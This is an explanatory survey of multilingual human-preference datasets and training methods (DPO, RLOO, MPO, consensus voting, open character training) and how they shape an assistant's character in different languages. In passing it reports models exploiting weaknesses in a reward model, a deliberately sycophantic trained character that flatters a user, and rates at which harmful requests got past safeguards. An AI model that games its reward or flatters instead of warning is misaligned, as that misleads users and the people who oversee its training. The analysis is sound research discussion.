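Until recently, human preference data was almost entirely in English. PRISM, a 2024 dataset built from the choices of 1,500 people with varied backgrounds, is only 1% non-English. The newer datasets differ in who took part and what they judged. Chance-corrected agreement scores are 1 if raters agree perfectly and around 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

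| | Community Alignment | HelpSteer3-Preference | CARE | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 233,319 comparisons | 40,476 samples, 8,063 of them multilingual | 3,490 questions, about 31,700 responses | 522 prompts, 4,099 pairs |
| Languages | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | 13 in the multilingual part | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese | Indonesian |
| Source of prompts | The project and the raters | ChatGPT users who shared their conversations | Native speakers and older datasets | Native speakers, some adapting existing material |
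| Raters | 3,603 people in five countries | Three to five fluent speakers per multilingual sample | 2 Chinese, 2 Arab and 5 Japanese speakers | Two groups of native speakers |
| What they judged | Which of four responses they preferred | Which of two responses was better, and by how much | Cultural appropriateness, from 1 to 10 | Relevance and fluency, from 1 to 5, and the best response |
| Agreement | Many raters per prompt, to record disagreement | 0.857 in the multilingual part, after filtering | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.965 for relevance, 0.862 for fluency |
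| Gain from training | Tested on PRISM prompts | Reward models about 10 points better, using all the data | 0.01 to 1.10 points out of 10 | Used to test judges |

In all four, models wrote most or all of the responses that people ranked. Speakers can reject a response that sounds foreign or misses the point, but they can choose only from the responses they are given.

### Giving raters something to choose between

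Community Alignment deals with that limit. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta describe a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a response that mentions their faith, and others a secular one. If a model writes four secular responses, the first group can't express its preference, and training on the resulting data can't teach the model that preference.

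To find out how often this happens, the researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and had professionals translate them. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose from four responses to each. Three of the responses expressed different values, and the fourth was an ordinary response from a Llama model.

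The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, people's scores clustered around the balanced response but spread widely in all directions. The 21 models that the researchers tested did not show this pattern, and in English nearly all their responses were secular and favored self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores.

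The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values. This comparison measures a character gap more directly than Anthropic's study of real conversations, because the models received translations of the same prompts. An LLM judge placed the responses on each dimension. It agreed with the researchers on 80% to 91% of the responses they labeled themselves, so small differences between languages may not be real.

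Sampling the same model repeatedly, the usual way to produce candidates, rarely gave people much choice. On average, only 15% of four-response sets included a traditional response, and 30% included one that favored survival values. Zhang and colleagues then asked the model to write all four responses at once and make them "represent diverse values", which raised the figures to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

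The researchers used prompts from PRISM to test how the variety of candidate responses affects training. An LLM judge picked the response that better fit a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. With ordinary candidates, the trained models beat the originals at expressing the value only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied candidates, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same judge supplied the training labels and scored the results, the experiment shows that varied candidates make a preference learnable, but not that people liked the trained models better.

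In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, raters chose among three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary Llama response, then continued with prompts of their own. Sixty-six percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. On 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, so a developer can see whether speakers of a language mostly agree or are divided. If Hindi speakers are divided, for example, the majority's choice would be a poor guide to what a particular Hindi speaker wants.

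### When raters agree and when they don't

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA collected the *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset to train reward models. Raters compared two responses, marking one as anything from "slightly better" to "much better" than the other, and explained their choice in one or two sentences of English. For the multilingual part, raters were told to mark down responses in the wrong language.

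For each sample, the researchers kept the three ratings closest together and dropped the sample if even those differed by more than two points. They took a large disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. The agreement score of 0.857 covers only the ratings left after this filtering, so it is weak evidence of how often speakers initially agreed.

Removing subjective cases is reasonable when a reward model has to recognize correct answers, but it may remove the comparisons most useful for training character. For example, one rater may like a response for being direct while another finds it rude, and that disagreement is about the assistant's manner. Filtering out such cases would leave mostly comparisons in which one response was more accurate or complete.

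Only 19.9% of the samples are multilingual, and 30.2% of those are in Chinese. Indonesian has the smallest share, at 2.1%, or about 170 samples. The 13 languages do not include Hindi or Arabic, the two in which Anthropic found Claude warmest.

Raters in the multilingual part chose "slightly better" more often than raters of the English material. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company supplying the English-material raters may have trained them to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The prompts date from before April 2023, when people may have expected little of ChatGPT outside English and asked it simpler things. With either explanation, the milder ratings aren't good evidence that speakers of these languages have weaker preferences.

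The high scores in the other two datasets also need careful interpretation. In CARE, additional native speakers re-rated responses to a sample of the questions, and their ratings closely matched the original ones. But these speakers were judging how well responses fit their own culture, and some of the responses came from models that knew little about it. It's easier to agree that an answer about a Japanese custom is wrong than on how warm an assistant should be.

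In *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), two groups of native speakers rated five responses to each prompt. The groups agreed almost perfectly on whether a response was relevant (0.965) and somewhat less on whether it was fluent (0.862). Agreement about character traits could well be lower still, since people have clearer standards for grammar than for tact.

Asking a model instead of a person would not avoid the difficulty. Wiyono and colleagues had models predict which of two responses the speakers preferred, a task where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 74.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 69.8% of the time with English instructions and 63.5% with Indonesian ones.

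### What the preferences improved

CARE has the clearest evidence that native speakers' preferences can change a model's responses. Guo and colleagues found that existing data had few questions about social norms and the everyday knowledge that locals take for granted. They asked native speakers who had studied abroad to write more of these questions, and suggested looking for posts about culture shock, since people often notice their own customs only when they leave home. The raters then scored responses from nine models, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-rated responses to each question as a preference pair.

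They trained four small models with DPO and tested each on 150 questions per culture, asked in the local language.

| Model | Chinese, before and after | Arabic, before and after | Japanese, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
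| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, but most gains were modest. Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start with more cultural knowledge benefit more. Mistral fits that conclusion, since it started low and barely improved, but Llama also started low and gained the most. Llama may have had knowledge it wasn't using until the training brought it out, while Mistral may have had less.

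The native preferences also worked better than general-purpose preference data with three to 17 times as many samples, so the content of the examples again mattered more than their number. Adding questions about foreign cultures also helped, raising one model's score on Arab culture from 2.98 to 3.50. As with local and global harms, the model seems to have learned something more general than what the examples covered.

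Cultural knowledge overlaps only partly with character. A model that learns which gift suits a Japanese wedding may still be just as likely to flatter the person asking. The gains from HelpSteer3-Preference are even less directly related to character. Reward models trained on the full dataset scored 82.4% and 73.7% on two standard tests, about ten points above earlier reward models. Four-fifths of the data was not multilingual, so those scores don't measure what the multilingual part contributed.

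### Asking about traits

Raters in these projects judged whether a response was better, more fitting or more fluent, so their ratings don't separate the assistant's traits from everything else that makes a response good. This matters in cases like that of the Hindi speaker who plans to deliver lunches by subscription.

Suppose a model writes two replies in Hindi to a user's business idea. One praises the idea warmly and suggests a budget for leaflets. The other says bluntly that the user's savings will run out before 400 people subscribe, and ends there. Many raters might choose the warm reply if asked which is more culturally appropriate. Ratings for relevance and fluency would not separate the two, since both replies are relevant and fluent. A reward model trained on the raters' choice would learn to favor replies that leave out the warning, although the raters may have objected only to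 its bluntness.

The developer can prevent this by changing the candidates. Following Zhang and colleagues, it could ask for four replies at once: warm with the warning, warm without it, blunt with it and blunt without it. Raters who like warmth can then choose it without giving up the warning. The questions have to change as well:

| Question to the rater | What the developer does with the answer |
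|---|---|
| If your cousin got this reply, what would they expect to happen to their savings? | Rejects any reply that leaves the reader thinking they will last |
| How sure does the assistant seem about that? | Rejects any reply that conveys much more or less doubt than intended |
| Which of the remaining replies would you rather get from an adviser you trust? | Uses the choice to set the manner in Hindi |

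The developer decides the right answers to the first two questions in advance and leaves the third, about manner, to native speakers. Raters don't need to know anything about business. They only need to report what the reply would lead a reader to believe, which also reveals when a warning is so polite that readers miss it.

The answers produce two kinds of preference pair. The first ranks a warm reply with the warning above a warm reply without it, which trains the assistant to be candid. The second compares a warm reply and a blunt one that both contain the warning. If most raters choose the warm reply, the pair trains the assistant to use the manner Hindi speakers prefer.

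If raters draw different conclusions about the savings, the reply is unclear and the developer should rewrite or discard it. If they disagree about which adviser they would trust, the developer should keep all their choices, as Community Alignment does, because the disagreement shows that one default manner won't suit everyone. Two raters per language, as CARE had for Chinese and Arabic, would be too few to tell whether a disagreement reflects a wider split or one person's taste.

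Community Alignment may already contain some of this information. For 44% of comparisons, raters explained their choice in their own words, and one preferred a response partly "for its measured advice". A developer could search these explanations for remarks about honesty, warmth or tact to see which traits people mention in Hindi and in English. But the remarks would cover only what raters noticed, and a rater who never saw a warning is unlikely to write that it was missing.

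## Training on preferences in many languages

Some methods train the assistant only on pairs of replies in which raters have marked the one they prefer. Others also use a reward model, or preferences the assistant has already learned in English. Nearly all the experiments on these methods measured response quality or safety, so their relevance to character depends mostly on whose preferences each method spreads to other languages.

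### How DPO learns from one pair

Suppose the Hindi speaker who plans to deliver lunches by subscription asks for feedback, and the developer has two warm replies. One warns that the savings will run out, and the other leaves the warning out. Raters preferred the reply with the warning. DPO computes a loss for this pair, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log σ( β log( P(y₊|x) / P₀(y₊|x) ) − β log( P(y₋|x) / P₀(y₋|x) ) )

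Here x is the request, y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ is the rejected one. P is the probability the model being trained assigns to a reply, and P₀ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become since this stage began. The function σ converts the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when training has raised the preferred reply's probability much more than the rejected one's. The setting β determines how much a given change counts.

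The probability of any particular reply is tiny, so it is easier to work with natural logarithms. These numbers are invented:

| | Reply with the warning | Reply without it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −120 | −110 |
| Log-probability, after some training | −118 | −113 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |

The two models are identical at the start, so both changes are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.5, the changes in the table give 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2.5. Since σ(2.5) is 0.92, the loss falls to 0.08. With β at 0.1, the same changes would leave the loss at 0.47, and training would keep widening the gap between the two changes. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from where it started.

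At a loss of 0.08, this pair now has little influence on training, but the model's log-probability for the reply without the warning is still 5 higher, which makes that reply about 150 times as likely as the reply with the warning. The loss depends only on how far the model has moved from the reference model. If the model had started out favoring the warning in English, the same changes in log-probability would have produced the same loss there, and the assistant would be candid in English and flattering in Hindi. A real training run has thousands of pairs and may move the model much further, but equal losses in two languages still don't show that the assistant has the same character in both.

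### Scoring fresh replies during training

DPO is usually an offline method, so the developer collects all the pairs before training starts. In online training, the model keeps writing new replies and a reward model scores them. The developer trains the model to increase this score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without that penalty, the model's text becomes less coherent.

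REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is an online method in which the model writes several replies to a prompt and a reward model scores each one. RLOO compares each reply's score with the average score of the others. If two replies score 7 and 4, the differences are +3 and −3, so training makes the first reply more likely and the second less likely.

Online training can correct habits that no one anticipated when collecting the data, such as a new flattering phrase that the model has started to use in Hindi. But it can only reinforce what the model already writes. If one in 50 of its Hindi replies warns about the savings, a sample of two will include a warning about 4% of the time, whereas an offline pair written with the warning includes it every time. Online training also depends on the reward model's scores, so a reward model that scores cheerful replies highly will produce a cheerful assistant.

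### The founding experiment

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches across 23 languages. An earlier project, Okapi, had used translated preference data to train a separate model for each language, but multilingual models without any preference training later outperformed Okapi's models. Dang and colleagues suspected that poor translations were the cause, so they designed their own data to steer a model away from translated text.

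The researchers took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and machine-translated them into 22 languages. Each prompt got two replies. Cohere's Command R+ model wrote one directly in the target language. An older model, Command, wrote the other in English, and the researchers machine-translated it. Cohere's reward model ranked the translated reply lower in 91% of cases.

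The researchers started with the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model, which had been instruction-tuned in all 23 languages but had no preference training. They trained it on each of four data mixtures, once with DPO and once with RLOO. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 200 prompts per language. The table gives the percentages of comparisons each trained model won and lost, averaged over the 23 languages.

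| Training prompts | DPO, won | DPO, lost | RLOO, won | RLOO, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 43.3 | 40.6 | 46.4 | 38.9 |
| 10,000 in each of five languages | 43.8 | 39.1 | 54.4 | 35.8 |
| About 2,200 in each of 23 languages | 47.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| 10,000 in each of 23 languages | 50.2 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 37.0 |

After RLOO training on English alone, the model won 46.3% of comparisons in the other 22 languages, lost 39.3% and tied the rest. Its wins exceeded its losses by about seven percentage points, so it had improved in languages that were absent from its preference training.

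Adding Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese to the English training data increased this transfer. In the 18 languages not in the training data, the RLOO model won 54.9% of comparisons and lost 35.5%. This result and the English-only result cover slightly different sets of languages, but the averages over all 23 languages rose by about as much. With DPO, the win rate in languages not in the training data hardly changed, from 42.9% to 43.3%. Preferences from a few languages can improve answers in many others, but in this experiment the improvement depended heavily on the training method.

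Under RLOO, replacing all but about 2,200 of 50,000 English prompts with prompts in other languages also raised the English win rate, from 47.5% to 53.0%. Under DPO, the same change lowered it from 52.0% to 44.5%. DPO's English win rate reached 57.5% when every language, including English, had 10,000 prompts instead of about 2,200.

More data didn't help RLOO, and on the largest mixture the model got markedly worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that it had begun to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, producing replies that scored well without being better. They think this may be easier in languages where the reward model is less reliable.

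The most successful runs, which used RLOO, also didn't use the preference pairs. RLOO needs only the prompts, because the model writes its own replies during training and learns from the reward model's scores. The contrast between direct and translated writing in the pairs therefore shaped the DPO models but not the RLOO models.

Neither signal was about character. A DPO model mostly learned to write less like translated Command and more like Command R+. If Command R+ tends to reassure people in Hindi and challenge them in German, the training would pass on both habits. The judge would not have penalized this inconsistency, because it was told to look for an answer in the right language that met the request, made sense and read fluently, and the test prompts avoided cultural references.

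The one visible change in manner was that answers got longer, which nobody had asked for. On a separate summarizing task, the starting model's answers averaged 138 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The best RLOO model averaged 171 and the best DPO model 234, about 70% more than the starting model. LLM judges can favor longer text, which makes the DPO results on that task harder to trust.

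The average across languages also hides large differences. After RLOO training on the largest mixture, the model won 62% of comparisons with its starting point and lost 26% in Hindi, but won only 49.5% and lost 42.5% in French. With 200 prompts per language, these figures are rough. More importantly, they measure how much the model improved within each language, not how similar its Hindi and French answers became. A large improvement in Hindi could make the answers in the two languages more alike or less alike.

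### What Aya Expanse combined

Cohere's researchers soon used these methods in two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, that cover the same 23 languages (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Aya Expanse*). They used both offline and online data for the preference training, which they found worked better than either alone.

For instruction tuning, the researchers trained a pool of teacher models for different groups of languages, had all of them answer each prompt, and used a reward model to pick the best answer as the training example. They then ran offline DPO, with the teachers' highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the preferred and rejected replies. Finally, they ran three rounds of online DPO. In each round, they had the latest model write several answers to each prompt, ranked the answers with the reward model, and trained on the resulting pairs. Further rounds added little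 and sometimes led the model to exploit the reward model.

The researchers also merged models by averaging their weights. They trained separate versions on different language families, with English, Spanish and French included in every group, and combined them after instruction tuning and after each round of preference training. Sharing some languages across the groups made the merged models more robust. Training a separate version for every language would have lost much of the benefit of cross-lingual transfer.

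The effect of each step on the smaller model is visible in its win rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B, averaged over 23 languages:

| Stage | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B, the previous model | 39.1% |
| Aya Expanse after instruction tuning | 48.2% |
| After merging | 53.3% |
| After offline and online preference training | 60.4% |

Preference training contributed 7.1 points of the 21.3-point total gain. GPT-4o judged these comparisons. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judge, the final model's win rate was 9.3 points higher, a larger difference than preference training made.

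The reward model is the most important part of this recipe for character, because it selects among the teachers' answers, then selects the offline pairs, and selects again in every online round. If it scores answers by the same standards in all 23 languages, it should pull them towards one manner, though not necessarily the one the developer would choose. If it favors encouragement in Hindi and precision in German, each stage will reinforce the difference. Win rates against Gemma can't show which of these happened.

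### Using an English-trained model as the scorer

A developer without a multilingual reward model can get scores from DPO. The fractions in the loss measure how much preference training raised or lowered the probability of a reply, so they can also be used to score new replies. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this score to transfer English preferences to other languages.

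They started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had DPO training only on English preferences, which an AI model had supplied. They translated 3,000 prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and had the model write ten replies to each prompt in each language. To score a German reply, they paired it with the English version of the prompt, preceded by an instruction to answer only in German. The score is

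β log( P(reply | English prompt) / P₀(reply | English prompt) ) − α × length

where P₀ comes from the model before its English preference training, and α sets a penalty for length. A German reply scores well if the English preference training made it a more likely answer to the English prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies become a preference pair for the German prompt. The researchers then train the model with DPO on the pairs from all five languages, together with a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred replies, and repeat the process with the improved model.

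The English prompt matters because the model learned its preferences from English requests. Scoring replies against the German prompt produced almost no improvement in German, though scoring against the French prompt helped in French. Translating the replies into English before scoring lowered performance in every language except English, probably because translation changed the replies being scored. Scoring untranslated replies against the English prompt worked best, even though GPT-4o agreed with the resulting choice in only 61% to 69% of sampled non-English pairs.

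After two rounds, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo across five languages, including English, rose 12.72 percentage points, from 13.71% to 26.43%. Replies also became a third longer, and with the benchmark's correction for length, the gain was 5.97 points.

The correction also changes the answer to whether the languages became more alike:

| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | English | Average of the other four | Difference |
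|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17.4% | 12.8% | 4.6 |
| After two rounds | 31.4% | 25.2% | 6.2 |
| Before, corrected for length | 17.2% | 11.0% | 6.2 |
| After two rounds, corrected for length | 21.2% | 17.5% | 3.7 |

Every language improved, including English, and without the correction English's lead grew. In a second experiment with lower-resource languages, Thai rose from 14.2% to 29.6%, while Swahili rose only from 3.4% to 6.3%. The scorer can choose only among replies the model is able to write, so if all ten Swahili replies are poor, it has no good one to choose. Similarly, it can't reward a warning about the savings if none of the Hindi replies contains one.

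The method also can't separate preferences worth spreading from those that only suit English speakers. Its score combines everything the English training rewarded, which might include candor but also bluntness, bullet points or a certain amount of hedging. A reply that follows Hindi conventions of politeness could score lower than one written in an American business style. The assistant would then behave more similarly in the two languages, and the measured character gap would shrink, but Hindi speakers might like the assistant less. Faults in the English model would spread in the same way. Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment for later work.

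### Matching the strength of a preference

In the DPO example, the loss became small while the Hindi model still favored the reply without the warning. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a reward gap, which is the average log-probability per token of the better reply minus that of the worse one. The gap doesn't depend on an earlier version of the model, so it shows which reply the model favors now and how strongly.

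If both Hindi replies are 60 tokens long, their per-token averages after the DPO training are −118/60, or −1.97, and −113/60, or −1.88. The reward gap is about −0.08, so the model still leans towards leaving out the warning. If the gap for the same pair in English is 0.5, the target is to raise the Hindi gap to 0.5.

MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, trains the model to reduce

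(β × gap in the other language − gap in English)²

for each pair. The English gap comes from the model before training and stays fixed. A second term penalizes changes in the model's internal representations of English prompts, so that it doesn't lose its English abilities.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to safety, where the better reply refuses a harmful request and the worse one complies. They translated 100 English pairs into six languages and trained Llama 3.1 8B on all 700 pairs, including the English originals. The table compares MPO with DPO on the same data. The last three columns give the share of harmful requests that got past the model's safeguards in a separate test.

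| Language | Reward gap before training | Before training | After DPO | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 20.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |

Languages with a small reward gap were generally less safe. DPO cut the average failure rate by more than half but did almost nothing for Swahili, so the difference between Swahili and English grew from 23 points to 31. MPO reduced the difference to under nine points. A developer who looked only at averages would count both methods as successes, even though DPO widened the gap between the two languages. The improvement was smaller for Gemma 2 9B, which was safer to begin with. Its average failure rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8% with MPO and barely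 changed with DPO.

The results depend on which language is the target that the others are trained to match. Llama's average failure rate was 31.9% before any training. It fell to 6.0% with English as the target and 17.0% with Arabic, but rose to 44.5% with Swahili and 58.2% with Bengali. For Qwen 2.5, which its developers trained heavily in both Chinese and English, Chinese was a better target than English. English is a good target only where the model behaves best in English.

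Of the methods here, MPO comes closest to directly correcting a difference in character between languages. It has been tested only on safety, where people in most places agree on which reply is better, and Zhao and colleagues leave its use on cultural values as an open question. A developer could take pairs of replies that differ in whether they warn about the savings and train the model to prefer the warning as strongly in Hindi as in English. If the pairs differed only in politeness or directness, the same training would impose English manners on Hindi speakers.

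The formula also penalizes differences from English when the other language does better. Anthropic found that Claude stands out in Dutch for admitting its errors. If Claude's reward gap for such admissions is larger in Dutch than in English, MPO with English as the target (and β at 1) would shrink the Dutch gap toward the English one. A developer who wanted to preserve the better behavior would have to choose the target separately for each trait, or penalize only the languages that fall below the target.

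### Training towards the majority answer

A developer can use the answer most common across languages as the standard, instead of choosing one language as the model for the rest. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, from May 2026, applies this idea to everyday cultural questions. In its example, a British user asks a question about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish.

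The method takes the following steps:

1. Ask the model the same multiple-choice question in eight languages, without mentioning any country.
2. Find the answer that the most languages chose. Skip the question if two answers tie for first place or if no answer has at least two votes.
3. Make that answer the preferred reply in every language. In a language that gave a different answer, that answer becomes the rejected reply. In a language that agreed, the rejected reply is a random other option.
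4. Leave out some of the questions, so that languages that rarely dissent have enough weight in the training data.
5. Train the model with DPO, processing all eight versions of a question together.

The researchers measured agreement between languages with a chance-corrected score that counts an invalid answer as disagreeing with every other answer. They also measured adherence, meaning how often the answer fits the country of the user persona in the prompt.

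A model can be consistent across languages without adhering to the user's persona. For example, it might give a user from Mexico the typical American answer in all eight languages. A model that gives this user the typical Mexican answer only when the question is in Spanish adheres to the persona in that language but is inconsistent across the eight.

| Model | Consistency without a user persona, before → after | Adherence to a user persona, before → after |
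|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.309 → 0.405 | 42.4% → 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 → 0.484 | 49.9% → 43.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 → 0.658 | 58.4% → 55.9% |

All three models became more consistent, but Llama followed the user persona less often, and its accuracy on questions about the eight countries in the training data fell from 69.8% to 62.0%. A softer version of the vote recovered most of these losses. Consistency also improved when the models wrote free-form answers, although they had been trained only on multiple-choice questions.

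A majority vote across languages doesn't depend on the English answer being right, but the majority can be wrong. The consensus answers favored the United States by up to 4.1 percentage points more than the models' original answers did, though this increase didn't carry over to the trained models. The votes also aren't independent, because the same model, with its English-heavy pretraining, gives the answers in every language.

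Applying the method to character could remove the behavior a developer most wants to keep. Suppose that in English, German and Russian the assistant warns about the savings, but in Hindi, Arabic, Indonesian, Spanish and Korean it only praises the lunch business. Praise would win the vote five to three, and training would teach the assistant to leave out the warning in every language. Its character would then be consistent, but English, German and Russian speakers would get worse advice than before.

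The distinction between consistency and adherence is useful here too, with the assistant's constitution in place of the user persona. A developer who measured only agreement would count the result of that vote as a success. Also checking the answers against a constitution that calls for honesty would reveal the failure.

The researchers point out that the same training could impose one culture's views on every language if someone replaced the vote with a chosen answer. They recommend the training only where an explicit user persona settles which culture's answer fits, and they recommend checking which countries' answers the model favors before release. For the warning about the savings, however, the developer needs a chosen answer. The developer could keep the parallel training in all languages, take the preferred reply from its constitution instead of a vote, and let speakers of each language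 judge pairs that differ only in politeness.

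## Carrying out character training in more than one language

Character training gives developers a way to turn a constitution's page of principles into thousands of examples of preferred replies. The companies that use it on their own assistants haven't published the full details, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a complete version, with code, data and trained models, in *Open Character Training*. They worked in English, but their method shows where a developer would have to make a choice about language.

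### From ten statements to a trained assistant

The researchers gave each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) 11 characters, ranging from humorous and poetic to sycophantic and deliberately malicious. All three models had already been through ordinary post-training, so each new character had to replace an existing assistant character.

Each character starts with a handwritten constitution of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter", as long as the banter is respectful. First-person statements let a model play the role directly, whereas an earlier Anthropic constitution, published in 2023, consisted of instructions for choosing between two responses. The researchers adjusted the wording after seeing how early models behaved.

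The next stage, distillation, uses DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, is the teacher and answers a set of prompts in character, with the constitution as a standing instruction. The small model, or student, answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains the student on these pairs of replies, treating the teacher's as preferred and the student's as rejected. The training examples leave out the constitution, so the student learns to show the character without being told to.

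Some of the prompts come from LIMA, a general instruction set. The rest are meant to elicit particular traits. For every statement in a constitution, the researchers wrote five prompts and had Llama 3.3 70B generate 45 more, or about 500 per character. They report that these prompts greatly reduced how much data the stage needed. This fits the earlier argument that a developer should count the examples that show a trait, not the total.

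In the last stage, introspection, the student writes its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, for instance by writing a letter to an earlier version of itself or a Wikipedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then use ordinary supervised training to train it on all 12,000 texts. They want the model to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. For example, a Llama model with a nonchalant character wrote a biography in which its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

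### What the training changed

Models' descriptions of their own personality poorly predict how people perceive them, so Maiya and colleagues measured which traits a model chose to show. They gave the model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without saying which it had picked. An LLM judge then guessed the choice from the model's reply to an ordinary user prompt. They used 25,000 such choices, covering about 150 traits, to rank the traits by how strongly the model favored them.

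The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before character training and 0.87 after training on the constitution for a loving character. The models began with different habits (Qwen was more formal, Llama more colloquial and Gemma more excitable) but came to favor much the same traits. A developer who wants one character in German, Hindi and English hopes for a similar convergence between languages within one model, but the experiment supports that hope only by analogy. Each model received its own full course of training, which corresponds to training in every language rather than training only in English and relying on the character to carry over. GLM 4.5 Air also served as the judge after writing the preferred replies, so it may have been unusually good at recognizing traits as expressed in its own writing.

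The researchers also tested whether a model keeps its trained character when an earlier reply in the conversation doesn't show it. The original model, without character training, wrote the first reply. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second. A separate classifier predicted which of the 11 characters the second reply showed. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, is 1 if it makes no mistakes.

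| Model | After distillation only | After distillation and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Without introspection, the models more often returned to the tone of an ordinary assistant. A conversation in another language might well have the same effect as that first reply, by bringing back habits the model learned in that language before character training. If so, introspection should matter more for a multilingual assistant than for an English-only one, but nobody has run the test with a change of language.

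Maiya and colleagues say that the training changes manner more than content. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the original Llama refuses curtly, the caring version gently suggests healthier approaches, and the sarcastic version jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger. But other examples in the paper show a change in content. When a user asks for help with an essay arguing that all music since the 20th century is objectively bad, the original Llama offers counterarguments, while the sycophantic version offers none and calls the user's perspective remarkable. The sycophantic character was meant to flatter, but a warm character could also stop offering counterarguments without anyone intending it.

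The "flourishing" character shows a smaller sign of this. Its constitution asks it to tell people hard truths, but after introspection it more often softened its direct answers with phrases such as "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing". If that can happen in English, a developer can't assume that a model trained on 12,000 self-written texts in Hindi will stay as candid as the distillation stage made it.

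The effect on general ability was mostly small. The researchers report notable losses only for the malicious character, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, also fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with the loving one. Its score on a commonsense reasoning test, however, rose by more than ten points.

The constitutions, handwritten prompts and published examples are in English, and the researchers chose the prompts for their robustness tests as a source of high-quality English data. They don't state the language of every dataset, but they report no results for any language other than English.

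### The language choices at each stage

The simplest way to extend character training to German or Hindi is to translate the human-written text and have models generate the rest. Translation and generation each leave a different part of the character uncontrolled.

| Stage | The shortcut | The more careful choice | What the shortcut risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Keep it in English or translate it | Speakers rewrite each statement | A word for the trait suggests something else |
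| Prompts | Translate the English ones | Speakers write situations that invite the trait | The trait appears only in situations familiar to English speakers |
| Preferred replies | Accept whatever the teacher writes | Speakers check a sample for the trait and for natural wording | The teacher shows the trait faintly, or in an English way |
| Introspection | Generate it in English only | Generate it in every language and check a sample | Self-descriptions and habits stay tied to English |

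The constitution is the easiest part to leave in English, because it never enters the training examples. GLM, the teacher model, could read English statements and write German replies. But the student would then learn teasing as GLM happens to write it in German, and the developer would have no German text to check the replies against. Won and Hu found that some models give noticeably different advice when they answer in another language than when they answer in English while playing a native speaker of that language. The language of the instruction and the language of the reply are therefore separate choices, and each needs checking.

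In a distillation pair, the teacher writes the preferred reply and the student writes the rejected one, so the replies reflect every difference between the two models, not only the trait. This does little harm in English because both models write fluently. In Swahili, a student with 8 billion parameters may write so poorly that the pair mostly teaches it better Swahili. If the teacher writes worse Swahili than the student, the pair teaches worse Swahili along with the trait.

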